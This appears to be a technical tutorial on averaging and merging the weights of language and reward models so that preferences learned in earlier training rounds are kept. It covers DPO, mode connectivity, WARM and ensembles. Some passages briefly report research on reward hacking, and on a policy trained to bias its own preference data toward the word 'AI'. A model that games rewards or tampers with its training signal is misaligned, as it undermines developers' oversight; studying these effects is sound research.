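# Weight averaging and model merging to retain earlier learned preferences

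## What is merged, and what would it mean for an earlier preference to survive?

Model merging combines the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of several neural networks into one network of the same size. The simplest method is to average each weight across the networks. Developers of language models use merging to combine skills that separate models learned and to make a single model more robust. Some researchers also propose using it to keep preferences that a model learned early and might lose later.

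Companies train assistants on people's judgements of which answers are better. Those judgements shift as products, annotators and standards change, so the training comes in rounds, and a new round can erode preferences learned in an earlier one. Retraining on old and new judgements together can remedy this, but it requires a full training run and all the old data. Averaging the weights of an older and a newer model takes almost no compute. Whether the average keeps the older preferences depends on which models are averaged and on how one tests for survival.

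### Preferences, reward models and policies

A preference dataset consists of prompts with pairs of answers, and a label showing which answer in each pair an annotator preferred. The annotator may be a person or a language model. Annotators often disagree. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper on averaging reward models, cites an agreement rate of 72.6% among the people who labelled data for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant.

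A reward model learns from such a dataset to give an answer a score. It is a language model whose output is a single number, r(x, y), for answer y to prompt x. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that turns a gap between two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers one answer:

$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

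Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The training loss is the average, over the dataset, of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. Only the gap matters. As the textbook-style *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, one can add any constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt without changing a single predicted preference. A raw score therefore has no absolute meaning, and a developer has to test a reward model on pairs that it did not see in training.

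The policy is the language model that writes the answers. Preference training usually begins from the SFT model, the model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains the policy to maximise the reward model's score minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence between the policy and a reference model. KL divergence measures how far one policy's output probabilities have moved from another's. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, give its loss in full:

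$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right]\right)$$

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the reference. The expression has the same form as the reward model's loss, with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the score, so we can test a policy on preference pairs much as we would a reward model. We can merge reward models, which changes the scores that guide later training, or policies, which changes the answers that users read.

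### Caution first, directness later

Suppose annotators compare answers to medical questions and prefer the ones that admit uncertainty and send the reader to a doctor. A developer trains an assistant on these preferences, the cautious dataset, and releases it. A year later, after complaints that the assistant hedges too much, a new team of annotators prefers answers that name the likely cause and the usual dose, and the developer continues training on this direct dataset. If someone then asks about chest pain, it is unclear whether the assistant still leans towards the answer the cautious annotators would have picked.

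Commercial models have moved this way. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with an explicit disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. The study tested only one model from 2022 and did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. The developers do not disclose how they trained these models, so it is unclear whether preference labels caused the decline.

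Bhandari and colleagues showed an earlier preference weakening in a controlled experiment. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that change while the main model stays fixed. They applied DPO first to pairs about helpfulness and then to pairs about harmlessness, both from the public HH-RLHF dataset. After the helpfulness stage, the model favoured the preferred answer more strongly than the base model did on 66.1% of held-out helpfulness pairs. After the harmlessness stage, this figure fell to 55.4%, where 50% is the neutral baseline. When they reversed the order, the harmlessness figure fell from 67.0% to 61.4%.

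Forgetting did not always occur. When the two objectives were instruction following and honesty, training on one slightly improved the other. The new training also did not seem to directly oppose the old, since the gradients of the two objectives were almost perpendicular in all settings, with average cosines between −0.007 and 0.028. Bhandari and colleagues suspect that forgetting comes from indirect drift or a lack of exposure to the old data, but they call the gradient evidence suggestive because it covers only the adapter weights. If they are right, one set of weights may be able to hold both preferences.

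### What the developer can do

*Sequential fine-tuning* trains the latest model further on the direct dataset alone. It takes the least compute and needs no old data, but the cautious labels can affect training only through the reference model.

*Joint retraining* trains the model from the shared starting point on both datasets together. *COPR* (2024), which proposes a method for learning preferences in sequence, treats joint retraining as the upper bound that methods using less compute try to reach. The developer must have kept the cautious dataset and must repeat the whole training run at every update.

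*Replay* mixes some stored old pairs into the new training. *COPR* replays 5% of the historical samples. Old data can also be used to limit how new training changes the model. *HPSv3++* (2026), a reward model for generated images, aims to extend an existing model to pictures from a stronger generator without spoiling its judgement of older ones. At each step, it also computes the gradient on a batch of old pairs and removes any component of the new gradient that conflicts with it.

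A *prediction ensemble* keeps the cautious and the direct model separate and averages their outputs. Ramé and colleagues stress that memory and inference compute grow in proportion to the number of models. The burden is heavier for policies, because every model has to run for every token of the answer.

*Merging* averages the weights instead:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{cautious}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{direct}}$$

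The merging coefficient λ, between 0 and 1, is the direct model's share of the average. If a weight is 0.20 in the cautious model and 0.60 in the direct one, λ = 0.25 gives 0.30. The merged model takes no more compute to run than either original, and a developer can try a dozen values of λ without further training. With M models and no reason to favour one, each gets a share of 1/M.

Many merging methods work with task vectors. A task vector is the fine-tuned weights minus the weights from which fine-tuning began, τ = θ − θ₀. If both models started from the same SFT model θ₀, the formula becomes

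$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + (1-\lambda)\,\tau_{\text{cautious}} + \lambda\,\tau_{\text{direct}}$$

which makes a cost visible: at λ = ½ each lesson enters at half strength. One can also add both task vectors at full strength, an approach called task arithmetic. *GTR-Turbo* (2025) lists it beside methods that weight each parameter by its estimated importance, drop some parameters at random, or settle disagreements between models over a parameter's sign.

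When the direct model was trained from the cautious one, as in the running case, the merge is the cautious model plus λ times the later update, so λ = ½ undoes half of that update. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) extends the idea to a chain of checkpoints, the saved weights from successive DPO rounds. The method learns each checkpoint's share of the merge from preference pairs, with the shares summing to one, and uses the merged model as the reference for the next round of DPO.

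Whether averaged weights behave like an average of the two models depends on linear mode connectivity. Two models have this property when the models on the straight line between their weights score at least about as well as an interpolation of their scores.

### How to tell whether a preference survived

Retention is how well a later model still agrees with held-out examples from an earlier preference dataset. For a reward model, it is the share of held-out cautious pairs in which the cautious annotators' choice gets the higher score. For a policy, the scores can be DPO's implicit scores or the average log-probability the policy gives to the tokens of each answer. Random guessing would score 50%. Backward transfer, as defined in the continual learning survey *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), is the later model's accuracy on these pairs minus the accuracy measured just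 after training on the cautious dataset. It is negative when the model has forgotten.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the reward models behind the characters in a Meta social chat product and reports their scores on dated batches of preferences. The model trained on data up to 23 September 2024 agreed with 72.5% of that batch's pairs from static conversations. A model trained on everything up to 29 December agreed with 74.2% of the same batch, so the September preferences survived joint retraining. The September model scored only 57.5% on the December batch, which shows that the later batch did contain something new. Nie and colleagues attribute the absence of conflict to annotation guidelines that they deliberately kept consistent, so this is a favourable case for retaining earlier preferences.

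Noisy labels can hide the loss of an earlier preference. In a separate test, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair. Training raised a reward model's accuracy from 59.0% to at most 60.2% on pairs with one randomly chosen label, and from 66.8% to as much as 71.0% on pairs where all three annotators agreed. If accuracy on single labels barely changes when a model learns a preference, it will also barely change when the model forgets it.

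The average score gap can also mislead, because a few pairs with large gains can outweigh many with small losses. In one of the runs by Bhandari and colleagues, on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, accuracy on the earlier helpfulness pairs fell from 67.3% to 57.4% while the average gap in favour of the preferred answers nearly doubled. Their accuracy measure only approximates retention, because it counts improvement over the base model. A pair can pass even if the policy still gives the rejected answer a higher probability.

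Researchers often use "forgetting" to mean the loss of something other than an earlier preference, such as general ability. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) measures forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on tasks other than the one in training, including mathematics, general knowledge and two safety tests. An assistant could keep all its mathematical ability and still completely lose a learned preference, such as caution about medical questions.

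KL divergence from an earlier model measures how far a policy has moved overall, regardless of subject. A policy may move far from the cautious model by changing its tone on cooking questions while keeping its caution, or move very little and still change its answer on chest pain. Penalising this distance doesn't guarantee that a preference survives either. When Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty from their reinforcement learning runs, the trade-off between new skill and lost ability stayed much the same, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. Their result concerns abilities and doesn't show how the penalty affects preferences.

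Average reward comes closer than accuracy on held-out pairs to measuring whether a preference survives, since a policy may rank two given answers correctly and still write a third that is worse than both. *COPR* uses fixed scoring models to grade what the policy writes on each earlier task. *LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) grades answers by their overlap with reference texts and by a language model's verdict. But these scores depend on the scorer, which can miss faults in an answer. For example, a reward model trained on the cautious dataset may give higher scores to reckless advice when the policy adds a disclaimer, which would raise the average.

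### When the norm itself changes

High retention is good only if the developer still wants the old norm, and a second dataset can stand in three relations to it.

The later annotators may *add* a new norm, such as rewarding answers that cite medical sources, while still marking down reckless ones. The Meta batches resemble this case because their guidelines stayed steady.

An old norm may *stop being labelled*. The new pairs might concern legal questions, or compare two equally cautious answers, so that no label bears on caution. The helpfulness and harmlessness data that Bhandari and colleagues used come close to this case. They found no pairs with flipped labels, and the prompts overlapped by less than 1%. Any loss of caution in this case is an unintended effect of training, and restoring it need not contradict any new label.

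The old norm may also be *reversed*, when annotators see the same pair and choose the other answer. Leaving ties aside, a reward model that agrees with the cautious annotators on 70% of such pairs agrees with the direct annotators on 30%. No value of λ raises both numbers, so choosing λ means choosing between the norms. Retaining old preferences perfectly can even be a fault when users' preferences change. *PEARL* (2026) reports simulations in which, with half of users' preferences flipped, a learner without online updates stayed at an average reward of 0.541, level with random choice, while the proposed method reached 0.641 after ten passes. Average reward does not show how many of the unflipped preferences survived.

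In their survey, Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish alignment forgetting from alignment conflict. They find that most methods address only forgetting, and that no dedicated benchmark contains conflicting norms. The running case mixes the two. The direct annotators overruled the cautious ones on the common cold, but may never have labelled a pair about chest pain. A single retention figure for the whole cautious dataset would combine a deliberate change with an accidental loss, so the developer needs to split the held-out pairs by whether the new annotators judged the same kind of question.

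## Why can the weights of two fine-tuned models be averaged at all?

Neural networks are not linear, so the average of two good networks can be useless. A network with two hidden units and four weights shows why. It computes

$$f(x) = a_1\,\text{relu}(b_1 x) + a_2\,\text{relu}(b_2 x)$$

where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. With (a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂) = (1, 1, −1, −1), the first unit handles positive inputs and the second negative ones, and the network returns its input: f(x) = x. Now swap the two units. The weights become (−1, −1, 1, 1), but the function stays the same, because the order of a sum doesn't matter. The average of the two weight sets is (0, 0, 0, 0), which outputs 0 for every input. At other values of λ the merged network computes (1 − 2λ)²x, so giving the second network a share of only 10% already removes 36% of the output.

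Large networks have the same problem on a larger scale. A hidden layer with d units has d! orderings, all of which compute the same function if the connecting weights move with the units. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10^3498 equivalent orderings for a plain network with three layers of 512 units, and about 10^55109 for the image classifier ResNet50. The random seed decides which ordering a training run ends up with. *REPAIR* (2022) reports a failure similar to the all-zero network in real averaged networks. The activations of hidden units vary less across inputs with each layer, until the deeper units give nearly the same output for every input.

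Averaging can also fail when two models differ in the scale of their weights. Multiplying a unit's outgoing weight by 10 and dividing its incoming weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged. If both weights start at 1, the rescaled weights are 10 and 0.1. Averaging the two pairs gives 5.5 and 0.55, which makes the output about three times too large, and a larger factor increases the error. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that such rescaling can make the error between two perfect solutions arbitrarily large. It suggests that averaging may work in practice because ordinary training reaches only a small part of these equivalent solutions.

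### Measuring the line between two models

The loss barrier measures how much worse the models on the straight line are than one would expect from its two ends:

$$B(\theta_A,\theta_B) = \max_{\lambda\in[0,1]} \Big( L\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\theta_B\big) - \big[(1-\lambda)L(\theta_A)+\lambda L(\theta_B)\big] \Big)$$

L is the loss on a chosen dataset. Two models are linearly mode connected on that dataset if the barrier B is close to zero. In the example with swapped units, using squared error and inputs whose squares average 1, both models have a loss of 0 and their average has a loss of 1, so the barrier is 1.

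*Do We Really Need Permutations?* by Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) uses this interpolated form. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* by Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), which established the term linear mode connectivity, subtracts the plain mean of the two models' losses from the peak loss between them. The recent *BUMP* (2026) does the same. The two versions agree when both models do equally well on the data, but an older and a newer preference model usually do not. Suppose the cautious model has a loss of 0.4 on cautious pairs, the direct model has a loss of 0.8, and the loss rises in a straight line between them. The plain-mean version gives a barrier of 0.2 only because the direct model's loss is above the mean. The interpolated version gives zero, so it is the better choice for models trained on different preferences.

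### Why a shared start helps

Researchers already knew that curved paths of low loss connect many separately trained networks, but straight paths were rarer. Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of a randomly initialised image classifier on the same data in different random orders, then measured the error at 30 evenly spaced points on the line between the two sets of trained weights. The error rose by less than a percentage point for a small network that classifies handwritten digits, but rose to the level of random guessing for every larger network they tested, even though both copies had started with identical weights.

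Frankle and colleagues then trained a single network for a while before copying it. Copies that shared at least the first 3% of training (for ResNet-20 on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10) or the first 20% (for ResNet-50 on the much larger ImageNet) ended up connected, with a barrier below two percentage points of error. When they gave the copies of two of the networks a full-length training run after the split, the barriers were indistinguishable from before, which suggests that the result isn't explained by later copies having less time to drift apart.

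Starting both models from the same random weights is therefore not enough. One plausible reason is that the units of an untrained network don't have roles yet, so two runs from the same start can give the same role to different units. After some training, the roles have largely settled. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, similarly attributes the connectivity of fine-tuned models in part to pre-training, which fixes how the neurons are arranged.

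In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet twice on each of several image collections, including photographs, clip art and chest X-rays. They generally found no barrier between the two fine-tuned models. Pairs trained from scratch had clear barriers, which shrank only slightly when both runs began from the same random weights.

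The fine-tuned models' weights were also closer together. On clip art they were 178 apart, compared with 822 for the pair trained from scratch. But distance cannot be the whole explanation, because on the X-rays the distances were similar, at 200 and 255, and still only the pair trained from scratch had a barrier.

Neyshabur and colleagues ran two further tests that are closer to the problem of successive preference datasets. In the first, they interpolated between two checkpoints of a single X-ray run. This resembles the running case, where the direct model continues from the cautious one, so both lie on one training path. They found a small barrier if the run had started from scratch and none if it had started from pre-trained weights. In the second, they interpolated between models fine-tuned on different collections, such as photographs and quick sketches. Accuracy on a test collection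 was higher in the middle of the line than expected from the accuracy of the two original models. However, the correct answers were the same across collections, since a bird is labelled as a bird in both a photograph and a sketch, whereas new preference labels may contradict the old ones.

Networks trained from scratch can sometimes be merged too. Ainsworth and colleagues reordered one network's units to match another's, which connected two independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with no loss barrier. They also constructed a case in which no reordering works, using weights that ordinary training would not find, and concluded that connectivity comes from the training procedure, not the architecture. Ito and colleagues found that very wide networks hardly need reordering. At 32 times the usual width, averaging two independent ResNet-20 models lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.7 percentage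 points, and the loss barrier nearly vanished after they recalibrated the outputs' confidence. Their tests cover only small image tasks. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, still name two settings in which researchers commonly see linear connectivity: shared early training and aligned units. Models fine-tuned from one SFT model already share their early training.

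### From connected pairs to model soups

Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, trace the idea of averaging weights along a single training run to work on optimisation from 1988. They averaged checkpoints from late in training, and the resulting network classified new images better than a conventionally trained one.

In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) extended this to separate fine-tuning runs, citing Neyshabur and colleagues' findings as inspiration. They fine-tuned the image model CLIP on ImageNet 72 times with different training settings. The best single model reached 80.38% accuracy, and the average of all 72 reached 79.97%. They got a better result with a "greedy soup". They started with the best model, went down the ranking, and kept each further model only if adding it to the average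 did not lower accuracy on held-out data. This kept five models and reached 81.03%. On five test sets with unusual images, average accuracy was 47.83% for the best single model, 50.75% for the greedy soup and 51.45% for the average of all 72.

Models fine-tuned from the same starting weights can still be separated by a barrier, as Wortsman and colleagues sometimes found at high learning rates. Their gains on text were also smaller, between zero and 1.4 points on four classification tasks. All the models in a soup had trained on the same labels, so the experiment tested how well averaging improves one skill, but not whether an averaged model can retain two different skills.

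Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022), in *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 Large on positive film reviews and another on negative ones, using ordinary next-word training and no preference pairs. As they interpolated between the two models' weights, the perplexity of the generated text (how poorly another language model predicts it) stayed stable, so the averaged models still wrote fluently. The probability of positive sentiment rose smoothly with the positive model's share of the average.

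### When averaging weights resembles averaging predictions

A Taylor expansion explains why the weights of two models can be averaged when the models are close together. Izmailov and colleagues gave this argument for checkpoints from a single training run, and *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) proves it for any number of separately trained models.

Fix one input and let f(θ) be the model's output for it: a reward model's score, or one of a policy's logits (the raw scores from which it computes the probability of each next token). Call the merged weights θ̄ and the difference between the two models δ = θ_B − θ_A. Then θ_A = θ̄ − λδ and θ_B = θ̄ + (1−λ)δ. Expanding f around the merged weights gives

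$$f(\theta_A) \approx f(\bar\theta) - \lambda\,\nabla f^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2\,\delta^\top H\delta$$

$$f(\theta_B) \approx f(\bar\theta) + (1-\lambda)\,\nabla f^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\lambda)^2\,\delta^\top H\delta$$

where ∇f is the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives, both at θ̄. A prediction ensemble outputs (1−λ)f(θ_A) + λf(θ_B). In that sum the gradient terms cancel, which leaves

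$$\underbrace{(1-\lambda)f(\theta_A)+\lambda f(\theta_B)}_{\text{prediction ensemble}} - \underbrace{f(\bar\theta)}_{\text{merged model}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\delta^\top H\delta$$

Treating a merge as an ensemble means dropping the right-hand side, which measures how strongly the output curves along the line between the models. If the curvature stays the same, halving the distance between the models cuts the term to a quarter.

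For the swapped units, the merged output (1 − 2λ)²x has a second derivative of 8x along the line. At λ = ½ the dropped term is therefore ⅛ · 8x = x, which is the entire output of the original network.

Rofin and colleagues compared averaging in the weights with averaging in the logits. They added the difference between their positive and negative models to the original GPT-2 each way, and the curves for sentiment and perplexity were almost identical within the range from 0 to 1.

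Similar outputs do not always mean similar losses. Wortsman and colleagues derived an approximation for the difference in loss, which has two parts. One favours the merged model when the loss along the line is bowl-shaped. The other always favours the ensemble, and it is large where the original models disagree and the merged model is unsure. For a reward model judging a pair of answers, the second part is proportional to

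$$p(1-p)\,(g_B-g_A)^2$$

where p is the probability that the merged model gives to the preferred answer, and g_A and g_B are the gaps between the two answers' scores under each original model. It is therefore largest on near-ties over which the cautious and the direct model disagree, and these may be the very pairs that a developer most wants to check. Wortsman and colleagues tested the approximation only on image classifiers, where it tracked the measured differences well once they excluded the highest learning rate.

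### Connected on which data?

The barrier formula uses the loss on a single dataset, so the cautious and direct models have one barrier on direct pairs and another on cautious pairs. A low barrier on direct pairs does not imply a low one on cautious pairs.

A merged model can lose some of what was learned earlier even when the barrier on the old data is zero. Suppose the cautious model has 80% accuracy on held-out cautious pairs and the direct model has 60%. If accuracy changes linearly between them, the barrier is zero and the merge at λ = ½ has 70% accuracy. The merge has still lost 10 of the 20 percentage points lost in the direct training.

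In *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one copy of the language model T5 on MNLI and another on ANLI, two datasets that test whether one sentence follows from another. Along the line from the MNLI model to the ANLI model, performance on ANLI rose almost steadily and performance on MNLI fell almost steadily. No point on the line was clearly worse than both ends. This is a weaker test than the barrier formula, because a model partway along can score well below a proportional mix of the two end scores without scoring below both. Qin and colleagues also found that the models tended to lose the harder parts of the old task first. If preferences behave the same way, a merged assistant might stay cautious on questions where the danger is obvious but lose its caution on difficult ones, while its average score on the cautious dataset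 falls only a little.

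## What does averaging do to reward models?

Ramé and colleagues were the first to average the weights of reward models. Their method, WARM, combines several models trained on the same preference dataset, and a policy then learns from the combined model's scores. They wanted to reduce reward hacking, in which a policy finds answers that score well without being good. Their analysis also suggests what happens to something that only some of the averaged models have learned, although they were not trying to retain earlier preferences.

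### How WARM works

Every run starts from the same SFT model and scoring head, the final layer that turns the model's features into one number. Before the runs begin, the developer trains this head alone while the rest of the model stays fixed (linear probing). A head with random weights would distort the model's features during fine-tuning, which could break the connectivity that averaging needs.

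The developer then fine-tunes M reward models on the same preference dataset. The runs differ in the order of the data, the learning rate and the dropout rate (the share of units that training randomly switches off). In a variant called Baklava, they also start from different checkpoints of one SFT run, saved after 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 steps. The models have to differ enough to make different mistakes but stay close enough for their weights to remain connected.

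Finally, the developer averages the M sets of weights equally. This produces a single reward model for reinforcement learning, though the developer still has to do M training runs.

### Results on summaries of Reddit posts

Ramé and colleagues trained small PaLM models to judge summaries of Reddit posts. A much larger PaLM model labeled the preferences instead of human annotators. The training summaries came from versions of GPT-3, but the 92,000 test pairs came from several PaLM models, so the test measured how well the reward models judge unfamiliar writing.

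On these pairs, they interpolated between two checkpoints of one run, between two runs that differed only in data order, between runs with different learning rates, and between runs that began from different SFT checkpoints. The merged models' accuracy was generally at least as high as the interpolated accuracy of the two original models, and about the same as that of a prediction ensemble. The gains were small, since all the accuracies lay between about 75.8% and 76.5%.

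Averaging two checkpoints of a single run helped less, because early checkpoints were less accurate and late ones were too similar. Ramé and colleagues left it out of the final method. This result is relevant to the running case, where the direct model continues from the cautious one, although its second stage of training uses new labels.

Another experiment swapped 25% of the training labels and found that averaging the weights reduced memorisation. On the swapped pairs, the weight average agreed with the false labels less often than the prediction ensemble did. It did slightly worse than the ensemble on the correctly labelled training pairs, but better on the unfamiliar summaries, by less than a percentage point.

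The effect on policies was larger. A policy trained with the average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained with the best single reward model. The judge was the same large PaLM model that had labelled the training data, so the figure measures agreement with that model's preferences, not people's. Averaging ten reward models delayed reward hacking but gave no higher peak reward than averaging six. Ramé and colleagues suspect this is because the four extra models were individually less accurate. They compared WARM only with ensembles of two models because larger ensembles required too much computation, but an average of two models also beat an ensemble of two.

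Later methods have beaten WARM in their own tests. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) proposes InfoRM, a reward model that learns to discard information irrelevant to preferences. With GPT-4 as judge, both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B policies trained with InfoRM won more comparisons than they lost against WARM policies on all four test sets. *PIRA* (2025), which averages a reward model's scores over several differently worded instructions, also generally did better than WARM. But its WARM baseline averaged three checkpoints of one training run, the variant Ramé and colleagues had rejected.

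All the models in a WARM average saw the same preference dataset. The experiments therefore measured resistance to noise and reward hacking, not retention.

### Why a lesson that few runs learn loses weight

To explain the result with swapped labels, Ramé and colleagues analysed a toy model with two layers. The first layer detects features of an answer, such as whether it is polite or recommends a doctor. In run i, the detector fᵢⱼ is 1 if the run has learned feature j and 0 if it has not. The second layer gives each feature a weight aᵢⱼ. With ideal training, this layer uses exactly the features that the first one detects, so aᵢⱼ = fᵢⱼ. If sⱼ(x, y) is what feature j contributes to the score when a model uses it fully, the score from run i is

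$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_j a_{ij}\,f_{ij}\,s_j(x,y)$$

Now suppose that each run learns feature j with probability pⱼ. A prediction ensemble averages the product of the two layers. Since fᵢⱼ is 0 or 1, its square equals itself, and with many runs the average tends to

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_i a_{ij}f_{ij} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i f_{ij}^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i f_{ij} \;\to\; p_j$$

Weight averaging averages each layer first and multiplies afterwards:

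$$\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_i a_{ij}\Big)\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_i f_{ij}\Big) \;\to\; p_j \cdot p_j = p_j^2$$

After weight averaging, a feature that 90% of runs learn has a coefficient of 0.81, close to its 0.9 in an ensemble, which averages the runs' scores. The coefficient of a feature that 10% of runs learn drops from 0.1 to 0.01. Runs memorise false labels through accidental details that differ from run to run, so averaging the weights suppresses these details more than averaging the scores does.

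The derivation assumes that features do not overlap and that a run learns each one completely or not at all. Ramé and colleagues add that a network with L such layers would give pᴸ. That cannot hold literally for a large language model, because with p = ½ and ten layers, a feature would keep less than a thousandth of its weight. Fine-tuning mostly makes small changes to features that pre-training has already built. For small changes, the Taylor expansion shows that the merged score is close to the ensemble's, which gives p. The square is best read as a warning that averaging weights can weaken a feature that few runs learned more than its share of the merge suggests.

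### A norm taught in one era only

Ramé and colleagues did not apply this result to datasets from different periods, so what follows is an illustration that extends their toy model. Suppose a developer trains a cautious and a direct reward model separately from the same SFT model. Only the cautious dataset teaches that an answer about chest pain should send the reader to a doctor. Only the direct dataset teaches that an answer should name the usual dose. Both reward accurate facts. With λ as the direct model's share, the norms keep these weights:

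| Norm | Prediction ensemble | Weight average | At λ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught in both eras | 1 | 1 | 1 against 1 |
| Taught in the direct era only | λ | λ² | 0.5 against 0.25 |
| Taught in the cautious era only | 1 − λ | (1 − λ)² | 0.5 against 0.25 |

An equal merge therefore favours what the two eras share. To keep the cautious norm at half strength, the cautious model would have to make up 71% of the merge, which would leave the direct norm with a weight of only 0.09.

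If the direct model continues from the cautious one, it may still have part of the old norm. For example, if the later training halved the cautious feature in each of two layers, the direct model alone would give it a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An equal merge would have 0.75 in each layer, giving a weight of 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56. So the amount of the norm lost in the merge depends on how much the later training erased. But if the direct annotators reversed the norm, the two models' weights for it have opposite signs and can cancel.

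A weakened norm can still decide many comparisons, because a reward model ranks two answers by the gap between their scores:

$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2) = \sum_j w_j\,\big(s_j(x,y_1)-s_j(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here wⱼ is the weight that feature j has kept. If the two answers about chest pain differ only in caution, every other term is zero, so the more cautious answer scores higher whether the weight on caution is 1 or 0.25. Accuracy on such pairs therefore stays at 100%.

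The outcome changes when caution conflicts with another norm. Suppose answer A scores 1 point higher than answer B on caution but 0.4 points lower on factual accuracy. The cautious model scores A higher by 0.6 points overall, and the equal ensemble scores A higher by 0.1, but the equal weight average scores B higher by 0.15. If most held-out caution pairs involve no such conflict, measured retention could be high even though the merged model fails on the few that require a trade-off.

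A smaller gap also changes the policy less. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, a standard result stated in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026). With β = 1, a 4-point lead multiplies the cautious answer's odds against its rival by about 55, while a 1-point lead multiplies them by about 2.7. Lowering β would restore the push towards caution, but it would also strengthen the effect of every other norm in the reward, along with any errors.

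### Biases that every run shares

Averaging fully preserves anything that all the models learned, including their common faults. Ramé and colleagues give the example of summary length, which WARM is likely to rely on if every reward model does.

To build a case in which this happens, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained a policy to write better answers when it used the word "AI" than when it didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41.2% of the resulting pairs, the preferred answer contained the word and the rejected one did not; the reverse was true in 0.12%. A reward model trained on these pairs gave the higher score to the answer with "AI" in 76.9% of new pairs with otherwise similar content. Under reinforcement learning, the share of answers containing the word rose from about 19% to nearly 100%.

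Hahm and colleagues tested specialised reward models, including WARM, as remedies, but none solved the problem without making the answers worse. The bias was in the preference data itself, so every run could learn it. Similarly, if annotators in both eras preferred confident-sounding answers, merging the cautious and direct models would preserve that bias better than it would preserve the cautious norm.

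Prediction ensembles have this weakness too. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) treats covariance between evaluators as central to when averaging them can reduce hacking, though not as a complete account. A textbook formula shows why it matters. If M reward models each have error variance σ², and any two have errors with correlation ρ, the error variance of their average score is

$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\Big)$$

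At ρ = 0.5, averaging six models leaves 58% of the variance and averaging ten leaves 55%, so adding more models soon makes little difference. At ρ = 1, averaging doesn't reduce the variance at all.

### What separate models preserve

A prediction ensemble keeps information that a merge discards, because it shows where the models disagree. Hahami and colleagues describe three common ways to combine the scores: take the mean, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty from the mean that grows with the variance. They derive a formula that connects them:

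$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_i e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big)$$

This approaches the mean score when β is large and the lowest score when β is small. Subtracting the variance divided by 2β from the mean gives an approximation, which is exact if the scores are normally distributed.

Suppose a reckless answer scores −2 under the cautious model and +2 under the direct model. The mean is 0, the lowest score is −2, and the formula with β = 1 gives about −1.3. If the merged model behaves like the mean, it scores this answer 0, the same as an answer that both models score 0. Hahami and colleagues therefore describe weight averaging as giving up the signal from disagreement to gain robustness.

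Taking the lowest score appeals to a developer who wants to keep an old norm, because the cautious model's low score for a reckless answer isn't diluted by the direct model's higher one. However, the direct model's low score for a hedged answer counts just as fully. The developer must also put the two models' scores on a common scale first, since raw scores have no absolute meaning. The more elaborate rules may not be worth the trouble, as Ramé and colleagues cite earlier work in which simply averaging the scores often did about as well as methods that use uncertainty.

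Ensembles can also combine models with different architectures, which plain weight averaging cannot. Their main drawback is the computing resources they require, and researchers have looked for versions that need fewer. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes merging the experts of a mixture-of-experts reward model, cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles that varied only the final layer.

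### Tests on different preferences

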